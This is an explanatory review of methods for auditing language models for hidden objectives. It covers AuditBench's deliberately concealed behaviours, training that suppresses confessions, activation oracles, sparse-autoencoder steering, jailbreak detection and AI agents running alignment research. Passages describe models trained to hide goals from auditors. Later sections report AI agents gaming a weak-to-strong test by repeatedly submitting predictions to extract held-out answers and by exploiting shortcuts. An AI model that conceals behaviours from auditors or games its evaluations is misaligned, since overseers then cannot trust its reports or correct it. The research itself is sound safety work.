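Unlike someone using a lie detector on a reply that has already been picked out, an auditor who receives a whole model must first work out what to ask it. Researchers study this problem with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a secret goal or behaviour and other people try to find it.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

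In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high training scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and then trained it to conceal that objective. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, four teams audited the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

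The game was blind but not independent, because Anthropic built the model and the same paper introduced user persona sampling, a technique in which the auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to hide something when writing as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user. The technique may happen to work unusually well on Anthropic's model, and using four teams does not rule that out, because all four audited the same model.

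People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can play it repeatedly because it doesn't remember earlier runs, although a newer agent may have read about the game during its training. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) therefore tested AI agents on the same model. An agent working alone found the model's hidden objective in 13% of runs, and combining the findings of many runs raised this to 42%.

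### AuditBench

With AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach from one hidden objective to 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary of the project, models trained on documents describing their hidden behaviour initially confessed to it on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on example conversations confessed on about 9%. To reduce this, the team collected confessions and had another model rewrite them to remove the admission. The team then trained some models to imitate the rewritten replies, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It trained the others with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also penalises the original confessions. After KTO, the rates fell to about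 2% and 1%, respectively.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It was told that the audited model had a planted behaviour, but not which one. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user persona sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
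| Prefilling with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| User persona sampling with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. The versions with generated prompts use a second model to write up to 100 varied prompts, then run them all and give the agent the results. Petri, a separate auditing tool, lowered the success rate to 30.9%, partly because its standard scenarios are mostly about sabotage and few of the hidden behaviours are.

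Text completion with generated prompts did best on the models that had learned from documents, finding the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on those with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO. On models that had learned from conversations and then had KTO, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 made the agent worse. This makes sense if models that learned from documents tend to reveal their behaviour when writing documents. The builders' choice of training method therefore affected which tool worked best. Text completion would have looked close to a solution if the benchmark had contained only document-trained models, and no tool would have seemed to help if it had contained only the hardest models.

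The effect of tools that read or alter a model's activations similarly depended on how the model was trained. On document-trained models with SFT, the five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. On models with KTO, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. This may be partly because the team had developed its tools on 12 models that all had SFT. But that cannot be the full explanation, because half of the 12 had learned from conversations, and the tools hardly helped on conversation-trained models even with SFT.

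### How much it helps to know the answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. In one test, a judge model that knew the hidden behaviour read the tool's outputs and decided whether each was strong evidence of that behaviour. In another, a model that did not know the behaviour read all the outputs at once and made ten guesses about what it was. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to help the agent, a mismatch the team calls the tool-to-agent gap.

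Part of the gap comes from how the agent used its tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Some tools also distracted it. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults.

The rest arises because clues are hard to recognise without knowing the answer. One model writes code that passes only the tests it can see, and presents this as a full solution. A tool that reads the model's activations found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests. Someone who knew the secret would see the connection, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Another model becomes increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The agent read summaries that described exactly this, but concluded that the model was flattering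 the user.

A researcher who tries a new tool on their own model organism is like the judge who knows the answer. They can sincerely find the output revealing when a stranger would have learned little from it. Blinding removes this advantage and stops auditors from choosing questions that lead towards the answer. But the size of the gap depends on the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues think it may narrow as agents improve, and a human expert might have recognised some of the clues that Haiku missed.

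Many tests are only partly blind. Cywiński and colleagues told their guesser what type of secret each model had, and for the gender models it only had to choose between two answers, so random guessing would be right half the time. *Distill to Detect* (2026) ran AuditBench's agent on models with a hidden preference for something, such as owls or Fanta. The agent was told to look for a preference but not which one, and a run counted as a success only if the final report named the exact thing.

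In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested a method on AuditBench models. The method trains a small share of a model's adjustable weights on examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour, even if hidden, should learn it faster than an ordinary model does. The method separated all seven of the AuditBench models they tried from the original Qwen model, most clearly when they trained 10% to 20% of the weights. But the test was not blinded, because the team knew each model's hidden behaviour when it chose the examples. The examples showed related behaviours rather than the hidden ones themselves, such as dismissing internal safety checks for a model that opposes AI regulation. A real auditor would still have to guess the right area first, and the team says it has not compared the method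 with others in a realistic audit.

### Activation oracles in their authors' tests

Outsiders have since tested one of the tools in AuditBench. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to answer questions about another model's activations. The user runs the model under study on some text, copies its activations, and inserts them into a question for the oracle, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of either the model it reads or the model from which that one was made.

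The question contains a placeholder for each copied activation. If **h** is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and **v** is the copied one, the oracle continues with

**h**′ = **h** + ‖**h**‖ · **v** / ‖**v**‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The formula rescales **v** to the length of **h** before adding it, so that activations from different layers have a similar effect.

The oracles learned from about a million examples. Some were questions about a model's instructions, and others were yes/no questions about a text. In the largest group, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the point the activations came from. None of the examples used activations from a fine-tuned model.

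The main tests used fine-tuned models, including those that Cywiński and colleagues trained to keep secrets. On the models that hide a word, the oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. On models that follow an encoded instruction, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. In a fourth task, an agent had to identify the harmful advice a model had learned to give, and the oracle was about as useful as an existing tool that needs tuning for each task.

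The oracles matched or beat every earlier method on three of the four tasks. The exception seems to be the task with encoded instructions, where prefilling had scored much higher.

These results were better protected than most self-built ones because the secret-keeping models and published scores for the rival methods already existed. Karvonen and colleagues also wrote only two questions per secret-keeping task and chose between them using separate validation prompts. But Samuel Marks, a co-author of the secret-keeping paper and AuditBench, was a senior author of the oracle paper. In AuditBench, oracles were among the best of the tools that use activations. On document-trained models with SFT, they improved the agent's results for eight of the 14 behaviours, and with their help the agent found the opposition to AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs, compared with one of 16 with chat alone.

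Karvonen and colleagues warned that the oracles often make wrong guesses without indicating uncertainty. They also noted that all their test models had been narrowly fine-tuned, which changes a model in fewer ways than realistic training does.

### The outside retest

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (March 2026), Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried the released oracles on ordinary Qwen models to see whether an oracle could explain what a model was doing as it reasoned through a problem. None of them had worked on the oracles, although Rajamanoharan and Nanda had co-written the secret-keeping paper.

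The oracle's answers were often too vague to check. A judge model rated 49.4% of them as generic, such as the claim that a model doing arithmetic "is uncertain about its calculations". Others were specific but wrong. One answer described a model as working out how many eggs two hens had laid, when it was working on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan.

Even a correct answer may be misleading. Because the oracles were trained to predict nearby words, they can reconstruct the text around an activation and use it to answer, which the team calls text inversion. An auditor who can already read the text gains nothing from this. The team therefore designed three tasks in which the surrounding text does not contain the answer.

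- **Arithmetic.** The oracle had to say what number a model was about to give. It kept answering "10" or "12", even when the right answer was −8,369.
- **Sycophancy.** A model switched its answer to suit the user's stated preference, then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. Given the whole reply, the oracle told such cases from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.60.
- **Missing information.** A model tried to solve puzzles that lacked a key fact. The oracle identified the missing fact in at most one of 54 cases.

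In an especially useful control for the last task, the team inserted short phrases from a model's work on a complete puzzle into its work on the incomplete version. The words at that point were the same, but the model now lacked a fact it needed. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases, so it was probably responding to the words rather than the model's state.

The sycophancy result is much weaker evidence. The test set had ten prompts that stated a preference and ten that did not. With one reply to each, an AUROC of 0.60 would have a standard error of roughly 0.13, so the result is consistent with both a useless detector and a fairly good one. A linear probe reached 0.77, but the team tested it on its training data. The number task has a weakness too, as the team acknowledges, because the right number could have been high on the oracle's list of candidates without coming first.

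The oracles did better at some things. They chose the right explanation for a model's change of direction from four options 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model given only the text. But there were only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers. The team also added a faint "pirate" direction to a model's activations, too weak to change the text noticeably, and the oracle described the model as thinking about the sea.

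The pirate result suggests why the two sets of tests disagree. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow behaviour may shift its activations in a constant direction, much as the pirate vector does. An oracle that detects such shifts well would do well on model organisms but could still fail to follow an ordinary model's reasoning from one sentence to the next. Karvonen and colleagues had tried to limit the shift by using models whose training data was mostly ordinary chat, but some of it may remain. If this explanation is right, both results are correct, and the original tests measured a narrower ability than the name "oracle" suggests.

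### The reply

The closest thing to a reply is *Building Better Activation Oracles* (June 2026), by Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues. Karvonen, who invented the method, and Nanda, one of the critics, are both co-authors.

They argue that the poor result on sycophancy is largely a calibration problem. Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "No" to everything, but the probability they give to "Yes" still rises when "Yes" is correct. On their own sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.83. Apollo's lie-detection probe had a similar problem with its threshold.

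This does not settle the matter, because Jakkli and colleagues had also reported AUROCs, which were only 0.55 to 0.60. The two tasks differed, and the earlier test was small. Bauer and colleagues also found that an oracle needs enough activations. When asked why a model was about to change its mind, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 from the last activation alone and 2.10 from the last 50, which was better than a language model reading the text.

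On other points they agreed with the critics. They blamed vague and invented answers partly on one of the training data sets and replaced it. With this and other changes, the score on a new benchmark, AObench, rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They built AObench themselves, but it targets the faults the outsiders had found. They still call the gains in capability marginal and say the oracles often invent things.

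*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), the ICML version of the critique, keeps the negative verdict but describes the faults as probably fixable. It also recommends running an oracle without activations as a standard check. One small experiment tested whether a Qwen oracle could tell if a Qwen model was censoring itself about Chinese politics. The oracle detected the censorship in five of nine cases with activations and in seven of nine without them. It was made from the same model, so it already contained the censored facts.

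### What the builder still decides

Blinding keeps the auditor from knowing what the hidden behaviour is, but the builder still decides which kinds of behaviour to hide and how to put them into the model. In nearly all of these tests, the builder starts with an ordinary model and adds one unwanted behaviour, so an oracle can be trained on the original model, which doesn't have that behaviour.

Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues trained oracles on models that already had a quirk, such as a liking for Italian food or a fixation on submarines. Each oracle rarely detected the quirk of the model it was trained on, but detected the other quirk about as well as an oracle trained on a clean model. They found the same weakness with the models that hide a word. Their explanation is that an oracle learns to ignore anything present in all its training examples, because it never helps to answer a question.

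This matters for real audits because an unwanted behaviour may develop gradually during a model's main training, leaving no clean version. Fornasiere and colleagues note that they studied the worst case, in which the behaviour is fully present from the start. An oracle made from an early version of a model might still work on a later one. But the earlier tests would not have revealed this weakness even if the secret had been kept from the auditors, because they all provided a clean original.

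The builder also decides what counts as having the behaviour. Before using AuditBench, Kane and colleagues tested the smaller models that Sheshadri and colleagues had made from Qwen 3 14B against preregistered criteria. Only seven of the 13 clearly showed the intended behaviour, although Sheshadri and colleagues' own checks had found the behaviours present. The two groups used different prompts and standards, so the other six models may show their behaviour on other prompts. But if a model shows no sign of its behaviour, the benchmark still counts the miss against the auditor. The check did not cover the larger Llama models, which produced AuditBench's main results.

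Finally, every AuditBench model has a hidden behaviour, and the agent knows this. An auditor is therefore not penalised for always reporting a problem, while in practice a false alarm could delay the release of a harmless model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included harmless models in a test at Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, which made them easier to catch. Two harmless models are also too few to estimate a false alarm rate, since an auditor who wrongly flags 30% of harmless models would still pass both about half the time.

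## Sparse autoencoders and AxBench: steering methods on an outsider's test

Some of the tools in AuditBench altered a model's activations to push it towards honesty. This technique, called steering, can push a model towards almost any topic or style. It requires a direction in the activations that represents the desired concept. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to find thousands of such directions at once, and interpretability researchers had put a lot of work into them by the time an outside group compared them with simpler methods.

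### How a sparse autoencoder works

A model's activation at a given layer is a long list of numbers, and a single number in it rarely stands for one thing. An SAE is a small neural network that rewrites this list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. The entries are called features, and the hope is that each represents one concept, such as baseball or error messages in code. If **x** is the activation, the SAE computes

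**z** = σ(W₁**x** + **b**₁) and **x̂** = W₂**z** + **b**₂

where **z** holds the features, σ sets the weak ones to zero, and **x̂** is the SAE's attempt to rebuild the original activation. Training adjusts the weights W and **b** to minimise

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ × (number of non-zero features)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second rewards sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once.

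Researchers don't specify which concepts an SAE should learn. After training, a language model usually labels each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly. To steer with a feature, researchers add its direction **d** (its column in W₂) to the activation, giving **x** + α**d**. Steering has no effect if the strength α is too low, and the steered model writes gibberish if it is too high.

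### What developers measured at first

Much of the early work aimed to lower reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. This measure favoured SAEs because they are trained to optimise both quantities, and it cannot be applied to rival steering methods such as prompting a model to talk about baseball.

Developers also showed striking examples, such as in 2024, when Anthropic researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet towards talking about the Golden Gate Bridge. An example like this shows that one feature works, but not that most do or that a prompt would have done worse. *EIS XIII* (2024), a critique of Anthropic's research on SAEs, argued that the demonstrations were cherry-picked and that there was no evidence yet that SAEs could compete on practical tasks.

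Later work suggests that the early measures are weak evidence that an SAE has found real concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs explained 71% of the variance in artificial data with known features but recovered only 9% of those features. On real activations, SAEs with partly random features were as easy to interpret as fully trained ones.

### The AxBench comparison

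In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, compared SAEs with prompting, fine-tuning and several simpler ways of finding a direction. They used SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind had trained on its Gemma 2 models, and tested two layers in each of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models. For each of the four layers, they took 500 concepts from the labels on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it.

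For each concept, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote 72 replies that included it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary ones. Most of the methods compared with the SAEs could learn from these examples, which cost less than a cent per concept.

The benchmark has two tasks. Detection tests whether a method can identify the concept in new text, and steering tests whether it can make the model include the concept in its replies to ten ordinary instructions. GPT-4o mini gives each reply three separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, relating to the instruction and reading fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a reply that gets 0 on any one scores 0 overall. The team tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best using five of the instructions, and scored it on the other five.

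| Method | How it works | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A language model writes an instruction to include the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of extra weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | Subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
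| SAE | Uses the feature that Neuronpedia labels with the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE with selection | Uses the feature that best detects the concept in the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

These are averages over the four settings. On the larger model, prompting scored about 1.07 at both layers, while the SAEs scored 0.19 and 0.14. Difference-in-means beat the SAEs on only 58.7% of concepts, counting ties as half, so the two were closer than their averages suggest.

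### Who had a stake in AxBench

AxBench is an outside test for SAEs, but it is a self-built test for ReFT-r1, which the same paper introduced. Seven of the eight AxBench authors had also developed LoReFT earlier, so the test isn't independent for that method either. Wu and colleagues offered ReFT-r1 as a replacement for SAEs, which gave them some interest in SAEs doing badly.

Prompting's win is the most trustworthy result, because prompting beat the team's own methods. ReFT-r1's lead over difference-in-means needs an outside test. ReFT-r1 and the fine-tuning methods were trained to imitate replies by GPT-4o mini, which also graded the steered replies, and this may have raised their scores.

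The team tried to give SAEs a fair chance. It drew the concepts from the SAEs' own labels and thanked Neel Nanda, one of the developers of Gemma Scope, for suggestions on choosing features. It also tried clamping, Anthropic's steering method, which fixes a feature at a set value instead of adding to the activation. Clamping did worse, with an average of 0.088. The SAEs were at a disadvantage on the smaller model, where the team had to use ones trained on the version without instruction tuning because no others existed at the time.

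The labels were a bigger problem. When the team used the examples to choose the features, the SAEs' detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so many of the original labels had evidently pointed to the wrong feature. However, the new score was only slightly higher than the 0.914 reached by a classifier that only counted words, and steering did not improve. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels, mostly written by GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini, contributed partly to the SAEs' poor results.

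### The reply: choose features by what they do

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that researchers had been wrong to choose features by their labels. A label describes the texts that activate a feature, but steering depends on what the feature makes the model write. One feature in their paper responds to the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately has no visible effect, and amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Amplifying a feature for hair, by contrast, makes the model write a sensible sentence about a girl with messy hair.

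To tell the two types apart, they compute an output score. They first find the 20 tokens that the feature's direction most directly promotes. Then they give the model the words "In my experience," and amplify the feature strongly. If the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens now has rank *r* in a vocabulary of size *V*, and probability *p*, the score is

(1 − *r* / *V*) × *p*

minus the same quantity without steering. This takes about six seconds per feature and needs no labelled examples.

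They applied the score to AxBench's concepts for the larger model, dropping features that scored below a threshold.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE without the filter, Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE with the strictest filter, Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
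| Prompting, Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but their unfiltered rerun accounts for 29% of the gain over the published score at layer 20 and 75% at layer 31. They suggest that the rerun scored higher because they sampled different instructions (Wu and colleagues had not released theirs) or because language models are unstable judges. They had also switched the judge to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

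Arad and colleagues also changed how the scores are calculated. Wu and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each reply and then average over replies, while Arad and colleagues average each rating over replies first and then take the harmonic mean. If one of two fluent replies includes the concept but ignores the instruction, and the other does the reverse, both score 0 under the original method. Averaging first gives 1 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, and their harmonic mean is 1.2. Averaging first can raise a score but never lower it, so comparing the new SAE scores with the old scores for ReFT-r1 and LoRA is unfair to ReFT-r1 and LoRA.

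The filter also makes the test easier. When a concept's feature has a low output score, Arad and colleagues drop the concept instead of looking for a better feature. The published scores for the other methods still cover all the concepts, and those scores might also rise if the methods could skip the concepts they handle badly. The higher average doesn't help someone who needs to steer towards a dropped concept.

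### What the reply implies for outside tests

Arad and colleagues still show that SAEs can steer better than they did in AxBench. The filtered and unfiltered scores in their own experiment used the same judge and formula, and the filter raised the score at both layers. Checking a feature's effect on the output lets a user avoid many features that will not steer. Wu and colleagues didn't have this check, so their average included features that an informed user would have rejected.

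AxBench could hardly have used the improved procedure, since Arad and colleagues published it four months later. The January score shows what users could expect from the SAEs and labels then available, and the later score shows what the improved procedure could get from the same SAEs. That procedure is partly a new method, and Arad and colleagues tested it themselves, trying four thresholds on AxBench and basing their headline claim on the best. At layer 20, one of the stricter thresholds gave a lower score than a looser one (0.338 against 0.373), so the exact figures depend partly on chance.

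Underuse could easily reverse AxBench's ranking of SAEs and difference-in-means, whose scores were close, but it matters less for the comparison with prompting. Even with a favourable judge, formula and choice of concepts, the best SAE score was only about half that of prompting.

### New labels for the same features

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to fix the labels. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag posts by topic, and looked for features active on posts with a given tag. They kept tags that appeared at least 50 times and features that passed a version of the output-score check, then took the 50 best matches. They tuned this procedure on one layer of Gemma 2 9B and seven of the websites, leaving another layer and four websites for testing.

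On several websites, the relabelled features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, though worse than prompting. The output-score check added only a little, which suggests that matching features to the right concepts mattered more. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features using the features' Neuronpedia labels, and the results largely matched those of Wu and colleagues. The low scores in AxBench were therefore not a fluke, even though Arad and colleagues had got higher scores without changing the features.

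However, the new concepts were easier. Prompting also did better on them, probably because a tag like "baseball" is simpler than many Neuronpedia labels. The procedure also selects concepts that suit SAEs, because it starts from the features and keeps the tags that fit them best. The ratings for including the concept are more informative, because the gap between SAEs and prompting on these ratings was wide with the Neuronpedia labels but nearly closed with the new concepts.

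Jørgensen and Hansen also set the steering strength separately for each feature and say that AxBench used one strength for all of them. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for every concept, so this supposed difference probably does not explain the improvement.

### A test by the method's own developers

Lack of skill is a less plausible excuse when the testers helped develop the method. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope published negative results on SAEs. Rajamanoharan was first author on the paper that introduced the type of SAE used in Gemma Scope. The team looked for a practical task that other people cared about and where it thought SAEs might have an advantage.

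The team chose to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The training data contained four jailbreaks, and the final test used two others. Both datasets also contained harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking how many words are in a dangerous instruction. The team expected a detector that used only a few SAE features to work better on new jailbreaks, because it would have less chance to learn accidental patterns.

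Instead, an ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used one SAE feature could not fit even the training data. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones. The team suspected that its SAEs had been trained on too little chat data, but training them further on chats closed only about half the gap.

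SAEs did help the team discover that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before comparing the methods, which benefited the linear probe and made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs.

Even when experts used them, SAEs were not competitive on a detection task that their developers had picked partly with SAEs in mind. Because the test concerned detection, it doesn't show how well SAEs can steer. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority, citing this result along with AxBench and other negative findings.

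Samuel Marks, who co-wrote AuditBench, objected that the task was a poor test of SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better detectors, because there was little reason to think that relying on a few concepts would help with new jailbreaks. He preferred a test where people inspect the features and decide which ones a detector may use. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, so losing to a simple probe still counts against SAEs.

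An overlapping group found that some of its own early successes had come from weak baselines. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that SAEs at first seemed promising for finding accidental patterns and poor-quality data, but that simple methods did about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recall that they had wanted SAEs to outperform other methods, but the advantage kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

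### Sparse autoencoders in 2026

Some researchers who moved away from SAEs still consider them useful for exploring a model and suggesting hypotheses that other methods can then check. Nanda's team now judges interpretability methods by their performance on measurable safety-related tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cites work at Anthropic on a Claude model's awareness of being tested, in which simple steering worked better than complex methods.

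Researchers are still working out how to choose features for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that a common approach, choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour, is not the best way to steer towards it. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) attempts to predict which features will respond to steering. The researchers first discarded features with almost no effect on the output. Even among the rest, the share that failed to respond at any strength they tried ranged from 2.7% at layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model to 46% at layer 36. The layer a benchmark uses can therefore make SAEs look much better or worse at steering.

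## Automated alignment researchers on public benchmarks

In the work on sparse autoencoders, people chose the features, labels and thresholds. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme ran two studies in which AI agents did this kind of work, devising alignment methods by hill-climbing. Agents can try hundreds of methods in a few days, so they may find better ones than people would, but they also have many more chances to fit a method to its test.

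### Learning from a weaker teacher

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked agents to train a strong model using only the labels that a weaker model gives. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (*a* − *w*) / (*s* − *w*)

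Here *w* is the weak teacher's accuracy, *s* is the strong student's accuracy after training on correct labels, and *a* is the student's accuracy after training with only the teacher's help. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the student to 75% has a PGR of 0.75. Because the gap is only 20 percentage points, each point of student accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05.

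The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion. On the main task, the student chose the better of two chat replies. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents never saw the correct answers for the test data, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this "essentially" turned the test set into a validation set, meaning data for choosing between methods. In an extreme case, an agent trained models from many random seeds and used the one that scored best to train the next generation. Agents also extracted the answers to the five items they were least sure about. Each item had only two possible answers, so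 an agent could change a single prediction and see whether the score rose. Limiting submissions prevented such tactics only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work.

The team had built two more tasks, in which the student judges whether an answer to a maths problem or a piece of code is correct. The agents found ways to do these without learning from the teacher. In maths, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. In coding, they ran the code against tests, or worked out which model had written each solution and how reliable that model was. The researchers had predicted none of this. The team had also built a second test split for each task with different material, such as harder coding problems, but methods that relied on shortcuts did well there too.

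### How far the methods transferred

The team therefore let the agents try to improve their scores only on the chat task, which was harder to exploit, and then applied two of their methods to maths and coding. It allowed itself to retune the settings but not to change the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The coding result was about twice the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse at coding. It relied heavily on the student's judgements before training, which were much poorer for code than for maths.

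The maths result is good evidence that the best method does more than exploit the chat test, because answers leaked from one task are useless on another. However, the same team built all three tasks, and both transfers used the same teacher and student.

A trial at production scale was less successful. The team used one of the agents' methods on chat preference data with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but according to the technical report it had reached 0.78 on the chat task, well below the leading method's 0.97. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the leading method would have done better.

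Wen and colleagues suspect that they got too little information out of the larger model because they only asked it to choose between A and B in a single token. They also say the agents tend to exploit features of particular data sets and models. They recommend having agents optimize on several data sets and testing the results on entirely new ones.

### Ten failures and their benchmarks

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), largely followed this advice. It had agents work on ten alignment failures, one at a time. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results and code. Each method trained a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents were not allowed to train it on answers from Claude or any larger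 model.

The agents climbed on three to five benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, the study calculates how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closes:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

It then takes the geometric mean across benchmarks. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40%, while the ordinary average would be 57%. If a method makes no improvement on just one benchmark, its overall score is zero. This makes it harder to win by doing very well on a single benchmark.

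For each failure, the team kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents. The table shows the best method's score on the benchmarks the agents optimized for.

| Failure | Benchmarks the agents climbed | Hidden benchmark | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Four tests of reward-seeking, one of tampering with a grading rubric | MACHIAVELLI, choices between reward and ethics | 96% |
| Deception | Three parts of MASK | DeceptionBench | 82% |
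| Prompt injection | Open-Prompt-Injection, two parts of Tensor Trust | InjecAgent | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | HarmBench, two parts of JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT | 67% |
| Social bias | Gender bias in letters and biographies, racial stereotypes | Stories about people in various occupations | 60% |
| Privacy violation | ConfAIde, PrivaCI-Bench, PrivacyLens | Another part of PrivaCI-Bench | 57% |
| Power seeking | Two scores from MACHIAVELLI, InstrumentalEval | Other games from MACHIAVELLI | 41% |
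| Hallucination | RAGTruth, LLM-AggreFact and multi-turn versions of both | SummEdits | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | LLM-Uncertainty-Bench, a calibration test, AbstentionBench | Science questions from SciQ | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Two parts of SycophancyEval, ELEPHANT | SYCON-Bench | 26% |

In prompt injection, a model follows an instruction hidden in a document or tool output. MACHIAVELLI is a collection of text-adventure games in which a player can gain by behaving badly.

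The team rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. Each capability test had only 200 or 300 questions, so a method could pass despite a drop of roughly 11 points. Chen and colleagues report that the score for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. They acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse in capability but not a smaller loss.

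### Climbing a single benchmark

The team ran some agents on only one benchmark to test whether using several mattered. On prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on Open-Prompt-Injection, the benchmark the agents had optimized for. It closed −11.9% and 2.0% of the gap on the two parts of Tensor Trust, where the negative figure means the trained model did worse than the original.

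However, the same method did very well on InjecAgent, closing 69.4% of the gap according to a figure in Chen and colleagues' paper. If the team had judged the method only by InjecAgent, the main experiment's hidden benchmark for prompt injection, they would have concluded that it generalised well, even though it failed on two other benchmarks. In the score model, InjecAgent was a single draw that happened to favour this method. The hidden-benchmark results in the main experiment should be read with the same possibility in mind.

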